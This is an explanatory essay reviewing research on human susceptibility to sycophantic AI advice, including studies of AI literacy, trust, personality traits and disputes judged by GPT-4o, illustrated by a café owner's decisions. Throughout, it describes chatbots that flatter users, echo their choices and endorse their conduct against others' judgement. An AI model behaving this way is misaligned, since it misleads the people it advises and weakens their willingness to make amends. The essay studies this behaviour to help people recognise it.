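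The kind of thinking an interface prompts may matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several prompts for people writing with an AI. People given a "what if" prompt overlooked errors in the AI's work more often than people given a prompt about assumptions. An owner who asked what her forecast assumes would have a good chance of questioning the doubled customer numbers.

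### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people attempted seven cognitive reflection problems, most of them with a chatbot they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

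In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. With the chatbot available, they got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the problems, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

Like a flatterer, the faulty chatbot gave the answer that people already found tempting. Someone about to write "day 24" would have taken its reply as confirmation. But it had no information about what they were thinking, didn't compliment them and would have given anyone the same answer.

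People higher in need for cognition did better in the first experiment when the chatbot was wrong. Each extra standard deviation on a five-statement measure multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 1.86. They also consulted the chatbot less. But once they had consulted it, need for cognition didn't reliably predict whether they followed its advice (odds ratio 0.74, 95% interval 0.36 to 1.51). In the second experiment, with 485 people, need for cognition had no reliable effect on following advice either.

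High scorers may therefore have avoided bad advice mainly by not asking for any, which would mean they missed good advice too. Some may also have been better at solving the problems themselves. Neither would help the café owner, who has already asked for advice and whose question is not a puzzle she can solve herself.

The pooled results of all three experiments are more favourable. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7.1% of the time. Each additional standard deviation of need for cognition roughly halved the odds of following the chatbot rather than correcting it (odds ratio 0.46, interval 0.33 to 0.64). If someone with an average score followed it in 79 of every 100 cases where they either followed or corrected it, someone one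 standard deviation higher would follow it in about 63.

This is the best evidence so far that need for cognition helps people reject bad advice they have asked for. It covers only wrong advice, so it doesn't show that high scorers kept accepting good advice. Shaw and Nave also found that the chatbot's accuracy made less difference to high scorers' results. But that would also happen if high scorers ignored the chatbot more often, since they would lose less from its mistakes and gain less from its correct answers.

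Ability may matter more than enjoyment of thinking. A two-minute test of fluid intelligence (reasoning through unfamiliar problems) predicted correcting the chatbot even more strongly than need for cognition did, with an odds ratio of 0.37. Shaw and Nave can't say whether cognitive reflection offers similar protection, because they used the reflection problems as the task and had no separate score for it.

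Their third experiment suggests that circumstances can also make people more discerning. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the two effects. The café owner has money at stake, but she won't get any feedback on her forecast until the second branch opens.

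## AI literacy, experience and subject knowledge

Until the second branch opens, the café owner has to judge the chatbot's reply by what she already knows. She might know how chatbots work, have used one daily for two years, or know the café trade well. It's tempting to call all of this expertise, but it covers at least four things, and someone can have one without the others:

- Tested AI literacy is how well someone answers questions about how AI systems work and fail. A person who knows that training on human approval rewards agreement has a reason to discount a chatbot's praise before reading it.
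- Self-rated AI literacy is how much people say they know about AI. It could help if they are right, or if confidence makes them readier to argue with a chatbot.
- Hours of use give people a chance to see a chatbot abandon a correct answer because someone pushed back.
- Subject knowledge lets people check the reply itself. An accountant who has never heard of reward models can still see that the forecast doubles the customer numbers without a reason.

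Many studies ask people to rate their own AI literacy. One such questionnaire, the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL), covers technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of these measures, treats SNAIL scores as perceived ability and reports that self-ratings only partly matched test results in studies that used both. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also describes a mismatch. Findings about people who rate their AI literacy highly may therefore not apply to people who actually know a lot about AI.

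### A four-minute lesson on ChatGPT

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested whether AI literacy helps by teaching it to 19 of 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The 19 read a text on how ChatGPT generates its answers, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. This took them 4.3 minutes on average. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT, which took 0.9 minutes on average.

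Each student then attempted eight maths puzzles meant for seventh and eighth graders. The puzzles came with screenshots of ChatGPT's solutions, half of which were wrong. Students could use ChatGPT's answer or pick from four others.

Some of the errors were obvious. In one puzzle, four people are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, but ChatGPT's working gave one of them an age of 6, and 21 of the 36 students accepted its answer. In another, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 students accepted the answer.

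| Group | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | Right decisions about the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 57.2% |
| Read the introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 62.5% |

The lesson seems to have made students reject more of the correct advice. Those who read it rejected 36.8%, compared with 19.1% in the other group (p = 0.025). They also accepted wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

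Applying the signal detection formulas for taking advice to these averages gives a d′ of about 0.37 and a c of about −0.15 for students who read the lesson, compared with 0.73 and −0.51 for the others. The lesson apparently made students more willing to reject ChatGPT's answers, but there is no sign that it helped them choose which ones to reject. These are rough figures from a small sample. The 95% interval for the lesson's effect on accepting wrong advice runs from a decrease of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 13, so the lesson could still have had a worthwhile benefit.

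Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known about ChatGPT's limitations. Those who read the lesson felt they had learned more than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations. They also didn't take longer over their decisions. Students who took longer accepted less of the wrong advice but also rejected more of the correct advice.

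The researchers doubt that the lesson simply put students off ChatGPT, because that should also have reduced their acceptance of wrong advice. But that acceptance did fall by 7 points, and the sample is too small to rule out a general aversion. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error, so short lessons can work.

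ChatGPT had solved the puzzles without knowing what the students thought, so its advice was not flattery. The experiment therefore shows how a lesson affects reliance on wrong advice in general.

### Longer and more specific training

Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who hadn't. In the workshop, pupils learned how chatbots fail and practised judging answers and revising prompts. Two days later, all 116 used a chatbot for six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Half the prompts left out important information.

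Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. Both groups accepted the complete prompts about equally often. After accepting an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 versus 10.3 out of 20).

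The researchers assigned pupils to groups by class rather than individually, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also didn't test whether pupils could detect sycophancy. But the results show why self-ratings are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. Pupils' answers to a questionnaire on topics such as their familiarity with ChatGPT and trust in it barely correlated with their scores (0.01).

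In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) trained people to deal specifically with sycophancy. They recruited 60 adults with little experience of chatbots, who ranked items for a survival scenario on their own, discussed them with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. Participants did this twice before the training and twice after it.

Everyone watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 people received general tips on writing prompts, while 32 learned to watch for agreement, leave their own assumptions out of prompts, and ask for criticism and evidence.

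After the specific training, the chatbot was much less likely to put a participant's wrong choices in the same positions as the participant had, compared with the comparison group (odds ratio 0.26). But it didn't repeat significantly fewer of those choices, and the final rankings were no more accurate. The training may have made the advice look more independent without removing the mistakes.

Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen to people who had never heard of it. The researchers also didn't report whether participants noticed the chatbot copying them. Better prompts can change what a chatbot writes without making anyone better at noticing flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a case where people's perceptions of the AI changed but its influence on them did not.

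### Feeling knowledgeable about AI

People who think they understand AI may be worse at judging how well they have done with it. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies. In the first, 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. On average, they got 13.0 right but estimated 16.5. In the second, which offered a bonus for accurate estimates, 245 people using ChatGPT got 13.3 right and estimated 17.1.

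Participants then filled in SNAIL. Those who rated their technical understanding higher had done no better on the problems but overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two studies. The link is small, since someone one standard deviation higher in technical understanding would overestimate by less than one extra question out of 20. The other two parts of SNAIL had weaker links, and of these only critical appraisal in the second study reached significance (0.14).

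So higher literacy was linked to worse self-assessment, but only when people rated their own literacy, and mainly for technical understanding. People who overrate their AI knowledge may also overestimate their logic scores. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem with self-reports. A proper test of AI knowledge might show no link, or the opposite one.

The studies also don't establish that ChatGPT caused the overconfidence. In the second study, people without ChatGPT got 9.7 problems right but estimated 13.6, so they were off by about as much as those who used it. The chatbot was also there to solve logic problems, not to praise anyone's ideas. Still, an owner who believes she understands chatbots might assume she has already allowed for their flattery.

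Self-rated literacy looks more useful in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). In this study, 199 people answered six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly, and participants could look things up elsewhere. They rated their familiarity with the topic after each question, and at the end they rated their familiarity with seven AI-related items and their general trust in chatbots.

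The table shows how the odds of a correct answer changed with each additional standard deviation in a factor, after adjustment for the other factors. A figure above 1 means higher odds.

| Self-rating | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot literacy | 0.86 (not significant) | 1.51 |
| Trust in chatbots | 1.72 | 0.69 |
| Familiarity with the topic | 1.42 | 0.64 |

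People who rated their literacy higher did better when the chatbot was wrong and did not clearly do worse when it was right. Well-calibrated trust should produce this pattern, which contrasts with the result of the Estonian lesson. However, higher literacy didn't significantly reduce agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers. These people may have been better at finding the right answer after rejecting the wrong one, rather than better at seeing that it was wrong. They also weren't significantly more likely to check other sources.

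Participants who used a warm version of the chatbot, which began every answer with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer as those who used a neutral version. This comes close to testing overt praise, although the chatbot was praising questions the researchers had written. But Yazan and colleagues don't report whether literacy moderated the effect, so that the warm style influenced people with higher literacy less.

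No experiment appears to have tested people's AI literacy and then checked whether a sycophantic chatbot influenced high scorers less. The closest evidence uses self-ratings or short courses.

### What hours of use teach

Frequent use might teach people that chatbots flatter them, but it might also make them comfortable with flattery. In Yazan and colleagues' sample, frequent users rated their literacy higher (a correlation of 0.41) and trusted chatbots more (0.33). More trusting people agreed with the chatbot more often, whether it was right or wrong. The extra trust could therefore cancel out any protection from literacy, and a study that measured only hours of use might find no effect. The debugging experiment was too small to settle the question, and in Johnson and colleagues' older experiment, computer experience did not protect people from flattery.

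Whether experience helps people notice flattery depends a lot on how they use the chatbot. A user who argues with one for ten minutes may learn more about its agreeableness than a user who has asked it for many recipes, because someone who accepts the first answer never sees the chatbot change it. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users in Fernandes and colleagues' studies rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question.

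Good experiences with AI don't necessarily build skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot corrected people's mistakes about misinformation at the time, but over four weeks they became less accurate at judging items alone. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that people need to experience an AI misleading them to build this skill, though this hasn't been tested for AI.

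### Checking facts and judging one's own conduct

Subject knowledge is the only kind of knowledge that can protect people who know nothing about AI from its flattery. If a chatbot accepts that 18 − 12 is 5, anyone who can subtract will reject the answer, even if they don't recognise it as flattery.

Subject knowledge gives only partial protection. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI offered a wrong suggestion without an explanation, tutors got the question wrong 66% of the time and the others 75.5%. The two groups didn't differ significantly when the AI offered no suggestion, so the tutors' advantage there seems to come from resisting bad advice. But the advantage wasn't significant when the AI gave its reasoning, so plausible reasons may also persuade people who know the subject.

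People can feel familiar with a subject without knowing it well. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, higher self-rated familiarity with the topic was associated with worse answers when the chatbot was wrong. Participants rated their familiarity after reading the chatbot's answer, so a convincing wrong answer may have made the topic feel familiar. Alternatively, they may have half-remembered the same mistake, since the researchers chose wrong answers that were common in search results.

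Subject knowledge can also improve the advice people get. Koyuturk and colleagues in effect tested this knowledge by comparing participants' first rankings with those of experts. Participants who started with less accurate rankings got worse advice. Each additional wrong item on a participant's list was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items on the chatbot's list. The researchers note that the model may just reuse whatever is prominent in the conversation, without any tendency to please.

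Subject knowledge is less help when the advice is about one's own conduct. Suppose the café owner asks a chatbot whether she should apologise to her sister after a quarrel about money. She knows more about the quarrel than any expert, but only from her own side, and the chatbot has only what she told it. If she checks its reply against her memory, the two will agree. She needs her sister's account to judge the reply, and she can't get that by studying.

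A family therapist in her position might notice that the chatbot never asked about the sister. But the therapist would still be judging their own quarrel, and would also want to be in the right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* describes this kind of validation as especially powerful because it affirms people's beliefs and their view of themselves without prompting them to change. In its experiments, people rated the sycophantic model as more capable and more moral than the non-sycophantic one, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

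Subject knowledge therefore probably helps people notice flattery about facts much more than flattery about conduct, but this is an inference. Researchers could test it directly by giving therapists and other people the same flattering advice, first about a stranger's quarrel and then about one of their own. If the inference is right, therapists' advantage in noticing the flattery should shrink in the second case.

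The café plan involves both kinds of judgement. An accountant could correct the forecast and a local shopkeeper could mention the closed cafés, but neither could look up whether the owner has the patience to manage two sets of staff.

### Should we call the models complacent?

Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that the word "sycophantic" gives people the wrong idea of the problem, because a sycophant wants to gain something and a language model can't want anything. The word originally meant an informer in ancient Athens, and although its meaning has changed several times, it has always described a person acting for a purpose.

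Germani and Spitale prefer to call a model "complacent" rather than "sycophantic" when it tends to go along with what users tell it because its training and design favour agreement over correction. Developers, unlike models, have motives and can be sycophantic. A company might deliberately use a complacent model to keep its customers happy, or a well-meaning team might produce one by accident. A team that rewards corrections might get a model that isn't complacent. Germani and Spitale argue that this wording would put responsibility on developers and institutions and direct attention to things researchers can measure, such as how often a model accepts a false premise.

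People who expect a chatbot to flatter them may look for compliments or a motive, but silent agreement often comes with neither. A warning that chatbots rarely challenge their users would describe that behaviour better and should help people notice it.

But "complacent" also describes a human attitude, and automation researchers already use "complacency" for operators who stop checking their machines. The word also fits overt praise badly, since a chatbot that calls a plan "brilliant" is doing more than failing to object. Researchers can avoid most of the confusion by defining sycophancy as behaviour, as many already do. An experiment could test whether learners would notice more under one name than the other.

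The suggestions for teaching are useful whichever term researchers adopt. Germani and Spitale want AI-literacy courses to cover confirmation bias (people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe) and how models follow a prompt's lead. In one exercise, students write a leading prompt and a balanced one on the same question, then compare the answers. The owner could ask why a second branch would succeed, then ask for the strongest evidence on both sides. This would give her two answers to the same question to compare, which the debugging students lacked.

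Koyuturk and colleagues taught similar habits without a paired exercise, and the final rankings didn't improve. People also have to realise that a prompt is leading before they can fix it, and Germani and Spitale suspect that many users don't. They therefore say that teaching people to write better prompts isn't enough if companies keep rewarding engagement, and that the organisations promoting these systems should share responsibility for how they design and evaluate the answers.

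## Self-esteem, attitudes to AI and sensitivity

People are likely to fix a leading prompt only if they suspect the chatbot will go along with it, and that suspicion may depend on temperament as well as knowledge. Someone who thinks poorly of their own work might doubt an AI's compliments, and someone who admires AI might believe them. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested several such differences in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in March 2026. They measured how much an AI's approval swayed people, but they didn't ask whether anyone had noticed flattery.

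### Quarrels, real and imagined

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. In one dispute, a man told his family at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife miscarried. The forum's users had decided against the poster in all four disputes, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster.

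Participants read a reply that agreed with either GPT-4o's view of the dispute or the forum's. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. In the first experiment (804 people), some replies sounded like a close friend and others like a machine. In the second (801 people), all the replies sounded like a machine, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them.

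In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers chose people who remembered something very similar to one of four mildly ambiguous situations, such as not inviting a sibling to a small party. They instructed one version of the model to treat the person's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as the opposite. They instructed both versions to stay polite and empathic. When the researchers gave the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, both endorsed people's actions about as often as the approving version did.

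The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with an approving reply than with a disapproving one. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
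| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

What people wrote to the other person changed too. With disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% with approving ones.

The effects were smaller for real conflicts. Someone who was in an argument already has a view of it, while someone imagining a stranger's Christmas has little to judge by except the reply. The café owner, who is asking whether to apologise to her sister, is closer to the people in the third experiment.

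These gaps don't show how much approval alone affected people, because the comparison was with an AI that condemned them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng and colleagues had no group that decided without AI. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral AI, and say people often took neutral replies as implied approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those with the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those with the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, but the result suggests the AI's criticism may account for part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found.

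### Less trust, but the same influence

People's trust in an adviser was a poor guide to how much it had swayed them. They trusted a reply more when the researchers said a human had written it than when they said an AI had, by 0.56 points for ability and 1.09 for morals. But approval made people feel more in the right by about the same amount whether they thought it came from a human or an AI.

Tone had a similar result in the 2025 preprint of the paper. Approval in a machine-like tone raised moral trust by 0.61 points, while approval in a friendly tone barely changed it (0.61 − 0.63 = −0.02). The difference was only just significant, but it fits Sun and Wang's finding that a complimentary chatbot seemed less authentic when it also took the user's side. Friendly approval still affected how right people felt they were as much as machine-like approval did, so some readers may have found the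 friendly version a little false and accepted its verdict anyway.

In the imagined disputes, people trusted the disapproving reply less, but well-calibrated trust should probably have favoured it, since the forum's users agreed with it. A Reddit vote is some evidence on a moral question, though it doesn't settle it.

Participants don't seem to have seen the approving AI as less objective than the disapproving one. The *Science* article says people frequently described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". "Frequently" may be too strong, because in the preprint's count only 7% of people's written comments on the approving AI mentioned objectivity. The figure for the disapproving AI was 8%, which wasn't significantly different. Both AIs had instructions to take a side whatever the facts. People volunteered these remarks, so many others may have thought the AI objective without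 mentioning it. In the political experiments that Hedrih describes, however, people saw the agreeable chatbots as more objective.

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues also asked people to rate how objective the adviser was. The more objective people thought it was, the more its approval increased their sense of being in the right (an interaction of 0.72) and reduced their willingness to make amends (−0.52). Believing in an AI's objectivity may make people vulnerable to its flattery. But people presumably rated the adviser after reading its reply, so those it had convinced may have called it objective for that reason. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to ask people how objective they think AI is before showing them a reply.

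### Who was swayed more

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people's traits moderated (changed the size of) the effect of approval on each of six outcomes. The traits were age, gender, race, attitude to AI, how often people used AI, how many AI models they had heard of or used, and the Big Five personality traits.

Only a favourable attitude to AI remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and only for one outcome in one experiment. In the first set of imagined disputes, each extra point on the attitude scale increased flattery's effect on feeling in the right by 0.31 points (corrected p = 0.0016). The published article gives nearly the same figures, 0.30 and 0.002, and reports this pattern only for that experiment. In the live conversations, the result wasn't significant (p = 0.08 before correction and 0.83 after). According to the preprint, there is no reliable evidence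 that the pattern applies when people have a personal stake.

The correction matters because the researchers ran so many tests. The corrected values in the preprint imply 21 or 22 tests per outcome in each of its two experiments, or about 260 in total. Chance alone would make about 13 of these significant at the usual 5% level, and the preprint lists 12 such results, so most of them are probably flukes. The attitude result is less likely to be one, since its uncorrected p-value was about 0.0001.

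In the preprint, approval reduced willingness to make amends more among people who liked AI. Each additional point of positive attitude increased the reduction by 0.21 points in the imagined disputes and 0.20 in the live conversations. Neither result was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a chance result in one experiment wouldn't usually recur at the same size in the next. The pattern was picked out of a long table afterwards, so someone should test it in a new sample before relying on it.

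Even if attitude matters, disliking AI protects people only partly. In the first experiment, the average effect on feeling in the right was about two points. For someone two points less favourable to AI than average, it would still be about 1.4 points.

People who liked AI seem to have given more weight to whatever it said, so they may not have a particular weakness for flattery. Averaged over approving and disapproving replies, each extra point of attitude went with almost no change in how right people felt (0.03). But the interaction between attitude and type of reply was 0.31. If the two groups were about equal in size, each point of attitude would go with feeling about 0.18 points more in the right after approval and about 0.13 points less after disapproval. If people who like AI do give more weight to whatever it says, the café owner's enthusiasm for AI would make her more likely to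 apologise to her sister if the chatbot told her she had behaved badly.

This doesn't show whether people who like AI notice flattery less. They may have missed that the reply was too kind, or they may have seen it as clearly as everyone else and still valued the AI's verdict. An experiment would need to measure both noticing and influence in the same people to distinguish these explanations.

### Why a trusting person isn't necessarily easier to flatter

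Attitude to AI had a much more consistent link to trust. In the preprint, each extra point of favourable attitude was associated with 0.31 to 0.41 points more trust, in both experiments and for both kinds of trust. Yet attitude did not significantly change how much approval increased trust. These findings are compatible because people who favour AI can trust it more overall without approval having a different effect on their trust.

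| Case | Reader | Trust in the disapproving AI | Trust in the approving AI | Added by approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude raises trust overall | Dislikes AI | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| | Likes AI | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Attitude is a moderator | Dislikes AI | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| | Likes AI | 4.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |

If attitude raises trust overall, someone who likes AI might trust it a point more than someone who doesn't, whether it approves or disapproves, and flattery would raise both people's trust by the same half point. If attitude instead moderates the effect of flattery, both would trust a disapproving AI equally, but flattery would raise trust far more in the person who likes AI. In both cases, people who like AI would trust an approving AI more, so a study that used only an approving AI couldn't distinguish the two.

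More agreeable people, who tend to be more cooperative and considerate, were more willing to make amends in both of the preprint's experiments, and they trusted the AI's ability more. But approval didn't sway them significantly more or less than it swayed other people.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. It's true that approval swayed people on average and that no trait made them immune, but these experiments could easily have missed moderators of a useful size. In the live conversations, the effect on feeling in the right was 1.03, with a standard error of about 0.115. If a trait divides people into two equal halves, the difference between the effects in each half has a standard error twice as large, or about 0.23. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need it to be about

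2.8 × 0.23 ≈ 0.64.

The effect could be 0.8 in one half and 1.25 in the other, over 50% larger, and the experiment would probably miss the difference. Correcting for 21 tests makes such a difference even harder to detect. The personality questionnaire also had only ten questions for five traits, and rough measures tend to hide real differences.

Other experiments haven't found a group that is clearly easier to flatter. In the three-week study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, neither agreeableness, prior trust in AI advice nor the strength of people's social networks changed the main effects of a sycophantic AI. The outcomes measured included how inclined people were to seek advice from AI rather than from friends and family, and how highly they rated themselves, so the result doesn't directly contradict the one on quarrels. But it counts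 against the idea that only isolated or unusually trusting people are at risk.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that regular users may be harder to push in the direction they already lean. Its 1,500 participants made choices such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. An ordinary chatbot gave them 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after using one than people who decided without a chatbot. This convergence was larger among people who used AI at least weekly (p = 0.02). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users allow for the slant and still learn something from the reply. But the researchers didn't randomly assign regular use, so people who find AI useful may already have been better at getting information from it.

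### Self-esteem

Low self-esteem could make people harder or easier to flatter. People find praise easier to believe when it matches their opinion of themselves, so someone who thinks they write badly may doubt that their essay is brilliant. But low self-esteem may make praise more welcome, as a few minutes of self-criticism did in Chan and Sengupta's advertising experiments. The same person could doubt a compliment and still enjoy it.

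A reader can be more doubtful of praise without being better at detecting flattery. For example, two readers could be equally good at telling flattery from deserved praise, each with a sensitivity (d′) of 1, but one could have a lower threshold for calling praise excessive because of low self-esteem.

| Reader | Flattery correctly flagged | Deserved praise wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| High self-esteem | 50% | 16% |
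| Low self-esteem | 84% | 50% |

Readers with low self-esteem notice more flattery, but they also reject half of the praise their work has earned. A café owner with low self-esteem might recognise a chatbot's enthusiasm for her second branch as flattery, then ignore the chatbot when it correctly says that her accounts are in good order.

Self-esteem may also affect how much flattery people get. Du and colleagues propose that users' personalities show in what they write and that models respond accordingly. They expect people with high self-esteem to draw more flattery in some contexts, and people who write in a deliberate or sceptical way to draw less, but they haven't tested these ideas. If they are right, a survey might find that confident people report more flattery from chatbots only because they receive more of it. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving everyone the same replies.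 Cheng and colleagues did this in their imagined disputes, but they didn't measure self-esteem.

Flattery may also change how people see themselves. In the political experiments that Hedrih reports, sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits. The three-week study of personal advice found no such effect compared with a neutral AI (d = 0.06, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small). Researchers studying self-esteem and flattery should therefore measure self-esteem before participants talk to the chatbot. Otherwise, they may mistake an effect of the flattery for a cause of believing it.

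### Praise-seeking

Some people want praise more than others, regardless of their self-esteem. Psychologists in Japan have a questionnaire for this trait, which they call praise-seeking. People with high scores tend to feel good after positive feedback and bad after negative feedback.

*Sincere praise and flattery* (Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2023) examined how students with different scores responded to honest and dishonest praise. The researchers scanned the brains of 34 students at Tohoku University and analysed the results for 31. The students had to decide quickly whether a grid of letter Ls contained a T. After each correct answer, one of three coloured cartoon faces gave feedback. An honest face said "Excellent! Nice" after fast answers and "Excellent! But slow" after slow ones. A flattering face said "Excellent! Nice" regardless of speed. The third face showed only a row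 of Xs.

On average, the students liked the honest face more than the flattering one and felt happier with its feedback. The right nucleus accumbens, a brain area that responds to rewards, was also more active during honest praise. So people can find praise more rewarding when it depends on how well they did, which is modestly encouraging for designers of chatbots that give frank feedback.

Students with higher praise-seeking scores had a smaller preference for the honest face over the flattering one (r = −0.42, p = 0.019). With only 31 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.67 and −0.08, so the link could be strong or very weak. Praise-seeking was not significantly linked to the difference in how happy the two faces made people.

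The experiment tested what students like once they know who is flattering them, not who notices flattery. The researchers told the students beforehand that the faces would give different kinds of feedback, and the students had 90 practice trials to learn which face gave which kind. Someone who scores high on praise-seeking might recognise a flattering chatbot immediately and prefer it anyway.

Students who are keen for praise might also dislike criticism more than they like flattery. About half the time, the honest face told students "But slow", which the flattering face never did. Keen praise-seekers might have disliked hearing this without feeling any special warmth towards the flatterer. To separate these explanations, researchers could add a face that gives honest praise after fast answers and says nothing after slow ones.

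Fujiwara and colleagues favour an explanation based on attention. When the honest face said that an answer was slow, a part of the parietal cortex involved in directing attention was less active in students with higher praise-seeking scores. The researchers suggest that these students were suppressing the negative feedback to protect their self-esteem. This is speculative, because brain areas have several functions, so activity in one doesn't reveal what a person is thinking. If it is right, praise-seeking could lead people to misread even a good chatbot. For example, if a chatbot told an owner who was keen on praise that her plan was excellent but that two cafés on the street had closed, she might take in only the praise.

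### Sensory-processing sensitivity

Elaine and Arthur Aron introduced sensory-processing sensitivity in 1997, along with a 27-item questionnaire, the Highly Sensitive Person Scale. Later researchers commonly divide the scale into three components. Ease of excitation is a tendency to feel overwhelmed, for example by having too much to do at once. Low sensory threshold is discomfort from things like bright lights and loud noises. Aesthetic sensitivity includes being moved by art and noticing fine details.

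Highly sensitive people might notice subtle cues of AI flattery, such as enthusiasm that is slightly too strong for a mediocre draft. But they might also respond more strongly to warmth, and so enjoy a flattering chatbot more and find a blunt one harder to bear. Both could happen at once if aesthetic sensitivity helps people notice flattery and ease of excitation makes criticism more unpleasant. Sensitivity would not help much with noticing silent agreement, where the reply may contain no subtle cue.

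The main experiments on AI flattery tested neither prediction. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure the trait, and their closest measure was neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood that overlaps with parts of the scale. In the imagined disputes, more neurotic people felt slightly less in the right, but neuroticism didn't significantly change the effect of approval.

A useful test would ask people to tell flattering replies from deserved praise, then measure how far a flattering reply changed their minds. Researchers should report the three components separately, because opposite effects could cancel out in a total score. They should also measure neuroticism, so that they don't mistake its effects for those of sensitivity.

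## How trust in a machine should change, and does change, after a fault is noticed

Once the café owner notices that a chatbot flatters her, she has to decide how much of its advice to keep, whatever her temperament. Probability theory gives a fairly exact answer, which is different for praise than for criticism.

Suppose she is also considering a market stall and thinks the plan is 60% likely to be good. An honest adviser approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, this adviser's approval should raise her estimate to

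(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 87%.

A flatterer might approve 98% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. The same calculation then gives a very different result for approval but a similar one for disapproval.

| Adviser | Approves good plans | Approves bad plans | Her estimate after approval | Her estimate after disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 20% | 87% | 16% |
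| Flattering | 98% | 80% | 65% | 13% |

She should therefore give the flatterer's approval little weight, but give its objections slightly more weight than the honest adviser's. The flatterer objects to 20% of bad plans and 2% of good ones, so it is ten times as likely to object when a plan is bad as when it is good. The honest adviser is eight times as likely.

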